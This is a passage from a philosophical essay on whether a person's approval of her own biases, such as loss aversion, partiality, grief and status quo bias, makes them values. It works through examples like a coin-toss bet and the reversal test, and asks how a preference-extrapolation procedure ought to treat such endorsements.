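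The figures for Brian and the cancer patient's wife do not fit this neatly, because people recommended higher percentages in those cases, not just a better mood. One difference is that those characters owed something to a husband or wife, whereas an award or an investment mainly concerns the person who hopes for it. A duty to someone else may justify an optimistic estimate where hope alone does not, which would match people's readiness to defend morally good beliefs but not merely convenient ones. But the methods also differ. Cusimano and Lombrozo asked about the most hopeful figure the evidence allowed just before asking what the character ought to believe, which may have encouraged people to give higher figures.

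### Staying the same person

Some people resist a correction because they think it would make them someone else. Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, ran four studies of whether young, healthy people would take drugs to improve their abilities and traits. Participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits they saw as fundamental to who they are, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as concentration. According to Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008), they ranked reflexes and rote memory as the least fundamental traits and empathy and kindness as the most. Their most common concern was authenticity.

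Whether people found an enhancement morally acceptable strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it, so their reluctance was not simply moral disapproval. Their preference for changing less fundamental traits disappeared when an advertising slogan presented a drug as enabling the person's fundamental self rather than enhancing it. Because the preference depended on how the drug was described, it is weak evidence of what people would want after careful thought.

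Someone who refuses a pill that would increase their empathy may also be objecting to the pill itself, and might be glad to become more empathetic some other way. Specker, Schermer and Reiner (2017), in *Public attitudes towards moral enhancement*, told 293 Americans about a 13-year-old bully whose empathy could be raised by either a daily pill or a video game, and found evidence that people care morally about the means.

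Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin avoided that problem by leaving out the method. In *Do People Want to Be More Moral?* (2020), 800 people rated their own traits and said how much they wanted to change each one, and 958 people who knew them well did the same for them. Both groups wanted less change in honesty, compassion and fairness than in anxiety, sociability and productiveness. The gap remained after Sun and Goodwin controlled for current levels of each trait, so it is not explained by people already being honest and kind. People generally wanted to improve most where they were weakest, but this was less true of moral traits.

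People can have only a weak wish to become more compassionate without wishing to remain callous. *Do people's desires to change their personality traits vary with age?* surveyed 6,800 adults and found that at least 78% of people at any age wanted to increase in each of five broad traits, including agreeableness. Sun and colleagues later asked 952 people what they would like to change to be morally better, according to WashU's *Motivations for taking the moral high ground*. People were more motivated to make moral improvements that would benefit themselves, PsyPost's *New study provides insights on people's motivations to be moral* (2023) reports. Some of those who leave their compassion as it is may therefore expect to gain little from having more.

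### Approval without an argument

Participants in these belief studies had less chance to reconsider than participants in the experiments on axioms. Those who said what Adam should believe saw their own accurate estimate on the screen and deliberately moved away from it. Those who judged the tipping studies saw a reminder of how much influence they had just admitted to. But Cusimano and Lombrozo did not give either group an argument for impartiality and then ask whether they wanted to revise their answers.

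Pointing out the bias would probably change little. Two people who disagree about puberty suppressants may both know that their moral worries shaped their conclusions, and both think this is right. Cusimano and Lombrozo suggest arguing instead for the value of impartiality, though they knew of no one who had tried this to reduce bias.

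## Is loss aversion still an error when its owner approves of it?

Ana's approval can make part of her loss aversion a value and leave the rest an error, because her refusal of the coin toss may have several causes. Losses may really hurt her more than gains please her. She may also expect them to hurt more than they do. And she judges the toss alone, without counting the other bets she will face. When Ana says that losses matter more to her, she is probably thinking only of how much they hurt.

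### How much losing hurts

Samuelson's colleague turned down the bet because of how he expected to feel, and people can be wrong about how they will feel. Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues (2006), in *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error*, gave 51 students $5 each and tossed a coin that would win them another $5 or cost them $3. (In a separate group, 16 of 21 people were unwilling to take this gamble.) The students predicted that losing $3 would affect them more than winning $5, both immediately and ten minutes later.

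The winners felt about as happy as they had predicted, but the losers felt better than they had predicted at both times. Twelve of the losers had also predicted their thoughts. Most had expected to dwell on their disappointment, but about three quarters reported thinking about the $2 they were still ahead. Kermer and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how easily they will explain a loss away. They add that people seldom learn this from experience because much of the explaining away is unconscious.

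These experiments are less informative about whether losses hurt more than gains please. In another study by the same team, 25 people played a card-guessing game that left them $4 up or $4 down, and afterwards the winners were no happier than the losers. If $4 made no measurable difference to anyone's mood, the game can't show how gains and losses compare when they are large enough to matter. Kermer and colleagues accept that large losses may hurt more than large gains please, though they expect people to exaggerate the difference. In a review, Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) report that people's happiness after winning or losing is unrelated to how loss averse their choices are.

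Suppose, then, that Ana decides with her λ of 2.5, but that losing really hurts her only 1.5 times as much as winning pleases her. Measured by her feelings, the toss is worth

0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 1.5 × 100 = +25,

so she is refusing a bet that would, on average, do her good. If she refuses in order to spare herself pain, the extra weight is an error by her own standard, and her approval can't make the forecast true. But she may have another reason. Perhaps she thinks that people should protect what they have, however they would feel about losing it. In that case it hardly matters whether her forecast is accurate.

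### Two tosses instead of one

Now suppose someone offers Ana two tosses on the same terms. She can judge each toss separately and add up the results, or she can judge the total:

| Result | Chance | Value if she judges each toss | Value if she judges the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two wins | 25% | +400 | +400 |
| One win, one loss | 50% | 200 − 250 = −50 | +100 |
| Two losses | 25% | −500 | −500 |
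| Average | | −50 | +25 |

The last figure is 0.25 × 400 + 0.5 × 100 − 0.25 × 2.5 × 200 = +25. *Myopic Loss Aversion and the Equity Premium Puzzle* (Benartzi and Thaler, 1993) uses this example to explain how Samuelson's colleague could reject one bet and accept several. The two columns differ only when Ana wins one toss and loses the other. If she looks at the total, the win more than covers the loss, so there is no loss for her to give extra weight.

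Ana therefore rejects each toss but accepts the pair. Her λ is 2.5 in both columns, so her wish to keep it is not a reason to use one column rather than the other.

Samuelson's colleague was in a similar position when he refused one toss but offered to take a hundred. Samuelson replied with a theorem about people who maximize expected utility. Suppose such a person would refuse a single toss at every level of wealth he could reach during the series. Then, whatever has happened in the first 99 tosses, he would rather skip the last one, so he prefers 99 tosses to 100. By the same reasoning he prefers 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

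The theorem doesn't apply to Ana if she judges the total. If she wins the first toss, the second can't take her below her starting point, so she wants to play it. If she loses the first, she values her position at −250, and playing the second improves that to 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 2.5 × 200 = −200. But if she counts from her new level of wealth after each toss, she will refuse every time. So choosing between the columns also means choosing how often her reference point moves.

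The colleague had told Samuelson that he accepted expected utility theory, so he may have made a mistake by a standard he endorsed. It is less clear which of his answers was the mistake. Samuelson thought it was accepting the hundred tosses. *Adding Risks* (Ross 1999) reports that some behavioral researchers think the mistake is refusing a long series of good bets out of faith in the theory. The colleague also said he would refuse a series of two. A person who judges the total accepts two tosses if his λ is below 3, so either the colleague's λ was at least 3 or he was not adding up the results.

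Samuelson suggested that his colleague should have asked for a hundred tosses at a hundredth of the stakes, because almost anyone who maximizes expected utility will take a favorable bet if it is small enough. That would not help Ana if she judges tosses one at a time. A toss that wins $2 or loses $1 is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 2.5 × 1 = −0.25 to her, so she would refuse each of the hundred.

The choice of grouping matters more when people save. Benartzi and Thaler calculated that investors with a standard degree of loss aversion (λ = 2.25) would find American stocks and bonds equally attractive at their historical returns if they evaluated their portfolios about once a year. In their model, a woman saving for a retirement 30 years away who judges her gains and losses annually chooses roughly the same portfolio as a man who will spend his money in a year. She might endorse her dislike of losses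 without ever having decided to judge her savings a year at a time.

Judging each bet alone has a reasonable defense. Benartzi and Thaler assume that the colleague does not have to watch the bets being played. If Ana has to watch, and every loss hurts before the next toss can make up for it, then −50 may fairly describe what she goes through.

### Letting her choices decide

Some economists try to avoid these questions about feelings by relying only on what people choose. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, treat one option as better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choices conflict, they leave the options unranked. This rule is very attractive because it never overrules a person's choices in favor of a "true utility" that somebody else has worked out for her.

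The rule supports Ana's refusal of the single toss as long as she refuses it however it is presented. The result for the pair depends on what counts as the same option. Bernheim and Rangel distinguish the options themselves from "ancillary conditions", such as wording or a default, which can affect a choice but which a planner should ignore. They suggest telling the two apart by asking what would stay the same if someone else made the choice for her. If Ana will watch both tosses anyway and only the wording of the offer varies, her choices conflict and the rule can't rank playing against refusing. But if she would watch each toss under one offer and hear only the total under the other, the offers give her different experiences, and she can consistently refuse one and accept the other.

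The rule does less well with mistaken forecasts. If Ana always expects losses to hurt more than they do, she may refuse the toss under every wording, and her refusal will then look clear. Bernheim and Rangel let an analyst set aside choices that people make while confused, but the analyst has to identify those choices.

That is difficult, as Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, found in experiments with more than 4,000 people. They compared three tests on people's reluctance to take small favorable gambles, which is closely related to Ana's refusal:

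- Checking whether people had misunderstood the choice gave no grounds for calling their caution a mistake.
- Looking for the same pattern in similar tasks without any risk, where it would certainly be a mistake, suggested that the caution was a mistake too.
- Asking people how confident they were in their decisions suggested that the mistake was a lack of caution.

Bernheim and colleagues distrust the last two tests. The pattern in the riskless tasks largely disappeared among people who realized there was no risk, and people often reported low confidence just because they couldn't know how a gamble would turn out. But the check for misunderstandings also missed many objectively wrong choices in those riskless tasks.

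They also doubt that any evidence could prove a person's objective wrong if she understands her options and picks the best one by her own criteria. That is a good argument for leaving Ana's λ alone if it reflects what she cares about. The argument doesn't apply if her λ reflects a false belief about how she will feel, because she has then misunderstood the consequences of her choice.

### Bias or preference as a switch

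Reck and Seibold (2023), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, leave the question to the planner. They write a person's welfare as

u(x) + y + π × v(x, r).

Here x is the amount of some good, u(x) is its value in itself, and y is what the person has left for everything else. The term v(x, r) is the extra gain or loss she perceives when she compares x with a reference point r. The planner sets π to 1 if this comparison reflects a real preference and to 0 if it is a bias.

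Some policies have the same kind of effect whether loss aversion is a preference or a bias. Many Germans retire exactly at the official Normal Retirement Age, which Reck and Seibold attribute to workers seeing a later retirement as a loss of leisure. In a simple model of loss aversion, raising that age by a year benefits workers in both cases. If loss aversion is a preference, they feel less deprived because they now compare their leisure with a lower standard. If it is a bias, they stop retiring earlier than is good for them.

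Paying workers large sums to retire later makes sense if their loss aversion is a bias, but it can reduce welfare if their loss aversion is a preference.

The simple model awkwardly implies that the retirement age should be as high as possible. Reck and Seibold show that the benefit can turn into a harm if workers also compare their consumption with a reference point. In the published version (2026), they report welfare gains only for "local" increases in the age.

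The same idea applies to Ana's coin, although their model has no gambles. Suppose someone persuades her to think of the 100 as already spent. Declining the toss then feels like a gain of 100, while the toss, which brings either 300 or nothing, is worth 150. She plays, and by this accounting she is better off whether π is 0 or 1.

For the original toss, however, limiting π to 0 or 1 is too crude. The toss is worth +50 if π is 0 and −25 if π is 1. If losing really hurts Ana 1.5 times as much as winning pleases her, the correct value is +25, which neither setting gives.

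Removing all of λ can also go too far. Thoma's *Merely Means Paternalist?* (2023) examines a proposal to estimate people's loss aversion, delete it, and infer what they should choose from what remains. Applied to Ana, this would have her accept any bet with a positive average payoff, including an even chance of winning 100,100 or losing 100,000. Thoma argues that the proposal imposes an attitude to risk that rationality does not require, even if expected utility theory is correct. So even if Ana is wrong to weight losses by 2.5, she may still be cautious without being irrational.

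### Better off by which judgment?

If Ana came to think of the 100 as already spent, she would probably approve of the toss and might thank whoever persuaded her. The question of how much her thanks would prove is close to one that Cass Sunstein and Robert Sugden disagree about. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler defend "nudges", which steer people's choices without removing any options, and say the aim is to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves."

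*Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) argues that this standard is usually easy to apply because people already have goals. A man with heart disease who wants to take his pills but forgets welcomes a text message from his doctor. Such help is paternalistic about the means people use, like satellite navigation, but doesn't change their goals. If Ana's goal is to avoid pain, telling her that losses hurt less than she thinks is the same kind of help.

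Sunstein also describes a harder case, in which Thomas is unsure about having an operation. If his doctor emphasizes what he could lose without it, he has the operation and is content. If the doctor emphasizes what he could lose by having it, he declines and is equally content. Sunstein concedes that Thomas's own judgment can't settle which advice to give, and would instead look directly at Thomas's welfare, or at what well-informed people choose when they have to decide actively. He adds that the standard is still useful because it rules out anything Thomas would regret.

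Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, agrees about the easy cases but doesn't think planners can rely on Thomas's contentment. Shortly before the operation, Thomas might read a website that stresses the risks and wish he had refused. Because his judgment depends on the context, planners can't use it to decide which context he should choose in. Those who want an answer tend to assume he has a hidden preference unaffected by framing, an idea Sugden calls "psychologically ungrounded."

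Ana's grouping of bets poses the same problem as Thomas's operation. She approves of refusing when she thinks about one toss and of accepting when she thinks about two, and we have no good reason to assume that a hidden Ana knows how many tosses to consider together. Measuring welfare, as Sunstein suggests, would help if she cares about the pain of losing, but not if she wants to protect what she has regardless of how she feels.

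But Ana can adopt a grouping if she doesn't already have one. Sugden proposes finding out how many people want help with self-control by counting how many use devices such as the "panic button" that locks online gamblers out of their accounts for a fixed period. Someone could similarly let Ana choose in advance whether to decide on each small bet as it comes or accept all the favorable ones as a package. For her savings, she could choose between a statement every year and one every ten years.

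### What her approval can cover

Ana's approval has the best claim to respect when it concerns the weight itself. She can know exactly what λ means, want losses to count for more, and make no mistake of fact or logic. Reflection may not change her mind either, since the students in the study by Benjamin and colleagues kept the inconsistencies related to a reference point. (Her loss aversion may itself make her reluctant to give it up, which is a separate reason for doubt.)

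If a person refuses bets to avoid the pain of losing, and her forecast of that pain is wrong, approving of her loss aversion doesn't make the forecast accurate. An extrapolation procedure could correct the forecast and let her decide again, without changing any weight she gives to losses for other reasons.

Judging bets one at a time is an error if she does it only because nobody has added them up for her. By refusing a hundred such tosses, she would give up 5,000 on average to avoid a less than 1% chance of ending up behind, and if she saw those figures she would probably want to play. If she sees them and still prefers to judge each toss on its own, perhaps because she knows she would suffer every loss as it came, that preference deserves the same respect as her λ.

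## Are partiality and emotional reactions errors at all?

Ana's approval could protect the weight she gives to losses from correction, but not a wrong forecast or a calculation she had never done. Partiality and grief may not need this protection, because some philosophers argue that they are not errors. The surveys in which people approved of a newlywed's faith in his marriage can't settle whether those philosophers are right.

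Suppose a father spends his Saturday helping his daughter study for an exam, although a child down the street needs the help more. Someone tells him that an impartial person would have gone to the neighbor's child. He could defend himself in three ways:

| Defense | What the father says | What would refute it | If he stopped approving of his partiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to reasons | "She's my daughter, and that is a reason to help her first." | Fatherhood gives a man no such reason | The reason would still be there, and he would be overlooking it |
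| Appeal to a good | "I couldn't love her as a father and treat all children alike." | A father can love his daughter without partiality, or such love is not worth having | His love would still depend on it |
| Appeal to preference | "This is how I am, and I want to stay this way." | He doesn't really want to | Nothing would be left of the defense |

Only the appeal to preference rests entirely on his endorsement. If fatherly love is a good only because people want it, the appeal to a good also rests on what he wants. But in that case he wants the love, and he may never have thought about the partiality.

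An extrapolation procedure should therefore depend on how the father defends his disposition. If he appeals to reasons, it can give him the facts and the best counterarguments and check whether he still thinks there is a reason. (A designer who wants an answer that doesn't depend on the father's opinion has to assume that answer, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described.) If he appeals to a good, the procedure has to check whether he wants that good and whether it depends on the disposition. His approval of the disposition is decisive evidence only if he appeals to preference.

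The first two defenses can also protect a disposition that the person herself rejects. A mother who has read a lot of moral philosophy might wish she cared about all children equally. A procedure that followed only this meta-preference would remove her special love for her son, even though her wish may be mistaken.

### One thought too many

The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a man who can save only one of two drowning people, one of whom is his wife. The man might think that she is his wife and that in situations like this it is permissible to save one's wife. Williams remarked that this gives him "one thought too many." His wife might have hoped that the first half would be enough. *The Alienation Objection*, from an online textbook on utilitarianism, describes how critics use the phrase against theories that tell people to pursue the greatest good of everyone. Their argument goes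 roughly like this:

1. A loving husband saves his wife because she is his wife.
2. An impartial morality would require him to check first that saving her is for the best.
3. A husband who has to check is not acting from love in the way that makes a marriage valuable.
4. Relationships like this are among the things that make life worth living.
5. So an impartial morality is a poor standard for calling his partiality an error.

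Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, agrees that these relationships matter a great deal, but denies that an impartial morality requires the check. He compares two devoted husbands. John explains that people should help each other when they are well placed to, and that he knows his wife Anne's needs better than anyone. Anne might be hurt to hear this. Juan says that he loves Linda and that doing things for her means a lot to him. When a friend asks about needier people he could be helping, Juan answers that the world is better when people can have relationships like theirs, and that nobody could if everyone kept asking who needed help most. He adds that family can't always come first.

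Juan doesn't look after Linda in order to do what is right, but he would try to live differently if he came to think his way of life was morally indefensible. Railton suggests that Juan may be a "sophisticated consequentialist", someone who is committed to living the life with the best consequences but not to calculating them for every decision. Similarly, a tennis player may win more once he stops thinking about winning.

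This reply defends partiality by appealing to a good, but it does not excuse everything a loving person does. Railton thinks an act can come from the best disposition someone could have and still be wrong. A person who has trained himself to help instantly in emergencies will sometimes do harm that a moment's thought would have prevented, and no practical training would make him act instantly in exactly the right cases. Similarly, the father may be right to be someone who puts his daughter first and still have been wrong to stay home that Saturday. An extrapolation procedure could count his staying home as a mistake without implying that he should love her less.

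Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, think Railton misidentifies the problem. In their view, what kind of relationship two people have depends partly on the conditions that govern it, and not just on their motives. If Juan would leave Linda as soon as the marriage stopped serving the overall good, she might feel that he isn't quite the husband she thought, however warmly he feels from day to day. Railton had pointed out that nearly all commitments have conditions, and that Juan's come from his moral character. But it matters a great deal how easily the conditions could fail. Few people would doubt a man's love for his wife because he wouldn't commit murder for her, but they might if he would leave her once he could do more good by spending his evenings on charity work.

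*The Alienation Objection* also describes a reply closer to ordinary utilitarianism, in which caring about the general good can include direct concern for each individual. The husband then needs no extra thought to care about his wife. But this reply does not defend partiality if he cares as directly and as much about the stranger in the water.

### A pill for grief

The widower who doesn't want anyone to shorten his grief is defending something that hurts him and may seem to do no good. *Love and Death* (Moller 2007) starts from research showing that most people recover from the death of a husband or wife much faster than people commonly believe. In one study, nearly half of the bereaved did not have even mild depression. In another, the effect on depression was significant only at two months. About one in ten bereaved people report a dramatic rise in well-being.

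These findings are simply good news if the best reaction to a loss is the one that most benefits the person who suffers it, a view Moller calls the Adaptive Theory. He is less cheerful for two reasons, the first being that a person's importance to others depends partly on how they would manage without her. If a baseball team does just as well after a player leaves, he mattered less to it than he thought. Similarly, a wife whose husband would be fine within months may have to conclude that she matters less to him than she thought.

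The other reason concerns the widower's own understanding. Moller argues that emotions are part of how people perceive value, much as the senses are part of how they perceive objects. Without grief, then, the widower can know that his wife is dead and still fail to take in how much he has lost. Understanding one's own situation is worth something, even when it hurts, so he has a reason to regret that his grief is fading, although he will feel better. This is an appeal to reasons, because it treats grief as a response to something real.

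Moller thinks we have reasons to regret our resilience to loss, though its benefits may outweigh them. He doesn't claim that people should grieve for longer. He asks readers who are unmoved by this view to imagine the Super-resilient, who would endure great suffering for their spouses but, when a spouse dies, shrug and check what is on television. Anyone who finds this troubling already accepts that feeling less pain is not all that matters.

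The premise that people perceive something through grief is open to doubt. In Practical Ethics' *Good Grief?*, the philosopher Roger Crisp discusses the drug that Helen slips into the wine in the *Odyssey*. A man who drank it would not weep that day even if he saw his brother killed. Crisp suggests that such a drug might take away only the unpleasant feeling, so that Odysseus' son could still think fondly of his missing father and keep searching for him. When a reader objected that grief is a response to reality, Crisp asked which aspect of reality he would miss without it. He could think only of the appropriateness of grieving, and he was not convinced that such a property exists.

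Louis Menand proposed a modern version of the drug in *The New Yorker* (2010). His pill removes the sleeplessness, the weeping and the loss of appetite, but leaves the mourner's love and memories intact. The widower would feel today the way he would have felt in six months without it. Menand guessed that most people would refuse it.

The philosopher Sean Greenberg (2010) would take the pill without hesitation. He holds that the thoughts are what matter in an emotion, and he compares the pain of grief to a headache, for which people take aspirin. Jennifer Church replied that the pain can matter even if it is not essential to grief, because it may force mourners to spend more time with important thoughts. She also thinks that grief keeps their longing alive and connects what they think to what they do. If she is right, a pill that removed the pain would take away more than Menand allows. She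 defends the pain by appealing to a good, and her defense depends partly on facts about how grief works.

The pill also helps show which reasons the widower can be relying on. Aaron Smuts, in *Love and Death: The Problem of Resilience*, argues that recovering should dismay us because we will stop caring about the person who died. That is no reason to refuse a pill that leaves love untouched. Moller's argument does give the widower a reason to refuse, but also a reason to regret feeling better in six months without the pill. If he refuses the pill and looks forward to recovering naturally, insight can't be his whole reason, unless taking in the loss once is enough. Perhaps he just doesn't want to be a man who feels no deep sorrow when his wife dies, a motive Menand mentions. If he can't say what would be wrong with being such a man, he is appealing to preference.

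### Job's second family

Some people would not exchange what they have even for something better. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended this attitude as a bias in favor of existing things of value. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, distinguishes valuing something as the particular thing it is from valuing it only for the amount of value in it. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, develops the case, which one can set out as follows:

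1. Some things, such as a great painting or a person, are valuable in themselves.
2. The right response to such a thing is to cherish that particular thing, and not only the value it carries.
3. Someone who would swap it for any slightly better replacement cares only about the value it carries.
4. So there is a reason to keep it, even if a replacement would be somewhat better.

Nebel's example is the Book of Job, in which God lets Satan destroy Job's family and later gives him ten more children. Having more new children, or more gifted ones, would not make things better for Job, because he had reason to want the family he already had.

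But Job loved his children, and the argument is supposed to cover things that nobody in particular loves. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* explains that Cohen distinguishes the value a thing has through its relationships with people from the value it has as the particular thing it is. So a critic can accept what Nebel says about Job and still reject the second step for statues, because a visitor with no tie to an old statue may have no reason to prefer it to a finer one.

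Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, suggests that consequentialists can also respond by denying that the replacement is better. If a cathedral's history is part of its value, a handsome new building may be worth less. In that case, a person who keeps the cathedral is choosing the more valuable building and isn't showing a bias. Sass allows that there may still seem to be a stronger reason to preserve such things than to create them.

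Cohen's bias poses a problem for procedures that ask what a person would want with full information, since Job could know everything about both families and still want the first. A designer could remove the bias by hiding from the idealized Job which children he already had. Nebel objects that a step like this assumes without argument that what already exists is irrelevant.

The argument doesn't protect everything that people are used to. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road at no cost, and few people would think that driving on the left is worth cherishing. Similarly, the argument protects a character trait only if the trait is valuable. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, conclude that Cohen's bias gives no sweeping objection to altering human traits, and may even support changes that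 preserve valuable ones. Ana would have to show that her loss aversion is valuable before she could use Cohen's bias to defend it.

### Favoring one's own ethnic group

A manager who prefers job applicants from his own ethnic group can use all of these arguments. He can say that they are his people, and that asking for a further reason is asking for one thought too many. He can add that solidarity is a good and means looking after one's own, that his culture exists and deserves to be preserved, and that this is who he is and who he wants to be.

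The last of these claims appeals to preference, and the manager can make it just as easily as the father can. If endorsement were the only thing protecting parental love, it would protect the manager's bias equally, and we would have to look to the harm to other applicants for a reason to treat the two differently.

The appeal to reasons is much weaker for the manager. The father has raised his daughter, and she depends on him, while the manager has never met the applicant. If the father learned that a hospital had sent him home with another family's baby 16 years ago, he would presumably go on loving the girl he raised. But if the manager learned that he had misread an applicant's surname and she belonged to a different group, he would no longer have any reason to favor her. Cohen's argument counts against the manager because he values the applicant as a member of a category, any equally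 qualified member of which would do, and not as the particular person she is.

Some ethnic ties do come with a shared history. Members of a persecuted minority may have hidden and fed one another, which gives them the same reasons for loyalty that old friends have. These reasons apply to the people who took part, including any outsiders who helped. Nebel also counts cultures among the things worth preserving, so a person can have good reason to teach his children a dying language. Neither consideration seems to justify preferring a stranger of one's own ethnicity for an accounting job.

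The manager's appeal to a good has some force. Railton traces ethnic identification, along with much religion and loyalty to institutions, to people's wish to belong to something larger and more lasting than themselves. This need is deep, but people can meet much of it by keeping holidays and speaking a language together, without turning anyone else away. Loving his daughter requires a father to give her more attention than he gives other children, but it doesn't require him to hire her over a better candidate. If he does hire her, his defense is not much better than the manager's. So these arguments support some kinds of favoritism within an ethnic group and rule out others within a family.

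Juan would change his life if he found it indefensible, but the manager might not. If the manager thinks that other groups work less hard, an extrapolation procedure can correct that belief and test whether his preference remains. He may then say that the others are just as able and need the job just as much, but that he still prefers his own group. Without a shared history to cite, he can defend his choice only by appealing to that preference.

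The origin of the manager's preference is not enough to discredit his endorsement of it. Railton notes that identities like the manager's often arise through socialization and prejudice, and the same upbringing may have taught him to approve of his own. But evolution and upbringing presumably also gave the father both his love for his daughter and his approval of that love.

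## When is approval of a bias produced by that same bias?

Ana dislikes losing things, and her loss aversion is one of the things she could lose. If someone offers to remove it, she may refuse simply because she is loss averse. Her approval of the bias would then be self-sealing, meaning that the bias helps cause the approval and that she would stop approving if she lost the bias and nothing else about her changed.

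We can check the second condition with a removal test, in which we imagine the person without the disposition and ask whether she would still endorse it. An endorsement can meet the first condition but not the second. For example, Ana's loss aversion may have led her to read about careful savers, and she may now approve of it for reasons she found in those books. Her approval could then outlast the loss aversion.

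### Two people who both refuse

Suppose a treatment would lower Ana's λ from 2.5 to 1. It would bring her gains of 150, mostly from good bets that she now turns down, and losses of 100, mostly in peace of mind. To Ana the treatment is worth

150 − 2.5 × 100 = −100,

so she refuses. If she gave gains and losses equal weight, it would be worth 150 − 100 = +50 and she would accept. Her refusal is therefore self-sealing.

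Ben's λ is already 1, and someone offers to make him as loss averse as Ana. He would gain 100 in peace of mind and lose 150 in good bets, a net loss of 50. Ben refuses too, so each of them approves of the way they already are.

Their refusals are less alike than they look. This table gives the value of each change for someone who judges it with Ana's weight on losses or with Ben's:

| Change | Judged with λ = 2.5 | Judged with λ = 1 |
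|---|---|---|
| Giving up loss aversion | 150 − 250 = −100 | 150 − 100 = +50 |
| Taking on loss aversion | 100 − 375 = −275 | 100 − 150 = −50 |

Life without loss aversion comes out better in both rows under Ben's weight, but neither change is worth making under Ana's. (The −275 is hypothetical, since anyone who weighs losses by 2.5 is already loss averse.) Ana's loss aversion would lead her to keep whatever she has, even a fear of dogs, so her refusal is little evidence for the merits of loss aversion in particular. Ben's refusal passes the removal test because he would also refuse if he judged the offer with Ana's weight.

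Asking people after the change does not help much. If someone made Ben loss averse against his will and later offered to change him back, he would be in Ana's position and would refuse. Ana would also refuse to go back once her λ was 1.

Ana may still be right to refuse. If losses really matter 2.5 times as much as gains to her, the treatment is worth −100 to her. She may also have a reason that doesn't depend on her λ. Perhaps people who mind losing things take better care of them, and losing that habit would add 70 to her losses. Even if she weighted gains and losses equally, the treatment would then be worth 150 − 170 = −20, so she would refuse it without loss aversion, though loss aversion would make her refusal firmer.

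### Neither more nor less

Electricity customers in California behaved much like Ana and Ben. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) describe a survey that offered them six combinations of price and reliability, including the one they already had. One group had reliable service, and the other had cheaper, less reliable service. In the first group, 60.2% wanted to keep their service and only 5.7% chose the other group's. In the second group, 58.3% wanted to keep their service and 5.8% chose the reliable one.

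The two groups may have had different needs, but something similar happens when people are given things at random. Experimenters gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, and about 90% declined to swap. Bostrom and Ord allow that the students may quickly have become fond of their gifts, which would not be an error.

Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is meant to detect status quo bias, which they define as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. If someone thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would make things worse, we ask whether changing it in the opposite direction would also make things worse. If she says yes, she has to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side of it. Few of the possible levels can be peaks of this kind, so it would be a coincidence if the present level were one.

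Ana may not want a λ of 1 or a λ of 4. Why, then, is 2.5 the right amount? Bostrom and Ord discuss four kinds of answer in connection with technologies that would raise human intelligence, and Ana could try them all:

- Evolution may have set the trait at its best level, as it probably did for the size of the heart relative to the body.
- Changing may cost more than the new level is worth.
- The change may be too risky.
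- A very large change might turn her into a different person, who would enjoy the benefits in her place.

The fact that a bias evolved is a doubtful reason to endorse it. Janhonen's *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* defends status quo bias on the grounds that innate inclinations probably have some lasting adaptive value. But as Bostrom and Ord point out, a sweet tooth was useful when food was scarce and is harmful now, and evolution favors whatever spreads our genes, whether or not it makes our lives go well.

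They also propose a double reversal test. In it, a chemical in the water supply lowers everyone's intelligence, and people take a permanent treatment that restores it. Years later the chemical disappears. Intelligence will rise above its original level unless people deliberately damage their brains, which hardly anyone would do. If so, it is hard to see why they should have objected to the higher level before the chemical appeared.

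In a double reversal test for Ana, a medicine could raise her λ from 2.5 to 4, and a permanent treatment could then lower it by 1.5, back to 2.5. When she stops taking the medicine, her λ will fall to 1 unless she has the treatment reversed. If she would let it fall, she was never very attached to 2.5. But she will make this decision while her λ is still 2.5, and may again judge that a gain of 150 doesn't make up for a loss of 100. The test exposes people whose preferences change with what they regard as the status quo, whereas Ana may just keep defending her 2.5.

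Reversal tests are harder to apply to values than to intelligence, because people use their values to judge which level is best. Suppose a father asks whether it would be better if he loved his daughter a little less or a little more. Either change would lead him to divide his time in a way that he now thinks is slightly worse. He judges both changes by his present love, so it is no coincidence that his present love seems best. But large majorities want to be more agreeable or more conscientious, which suggests that people are seldom so satisfied with themselves. When they do reject a change in both directions, then, it may be evidence of bias.

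### Can it be rational to refuse both ways?

Nebel thinks a person can consistently prefer x to y while they have x, and y to x while they have y, as long as they don't hold both preferences at once. Someone may object that it is arbitrary to care which option happens to exist. Nebel replies that caring about what exists now is no more arbitrary than caring about what is good for oneself, which also depends on who is doing the caring.

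Some preferences seem arbitrary. Nebel borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his pain on every day except future Tuesdays. He would accept hours of agony on a Tuesday to avoid five minutes of slight pain on a Wednesday. Nebel thinks this attitude is arbitrary because nothing about Tuesdays justifies it. Someone who thinks all reasons come from people's preferences can't say this, so they can't condemn status quo bias in this way either.

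A theory that recognizes other reasons might condemn status quo bias or defend it. Cohen's view that we have reason to keep existing things of value helps answer the reversal test. Someone who opposes both raising and lowering human intelligence can say that either change would damage ways of life that people have reason to preserve. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, since the benefits of greater intelligence may matter more.

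But Cohen's view may be attractive because of status quo bias. The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* calls the view a theoretical embodiment of the bias. Nebel also suspects that the two are connected, but he concludes that the bias is sometimes rational. The connection alone doesn't show who is right. Nebel warns, though, that people may use Cohen's view to rationalize keeping the status quo, especially an unjust one.

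### Wanting what one can get

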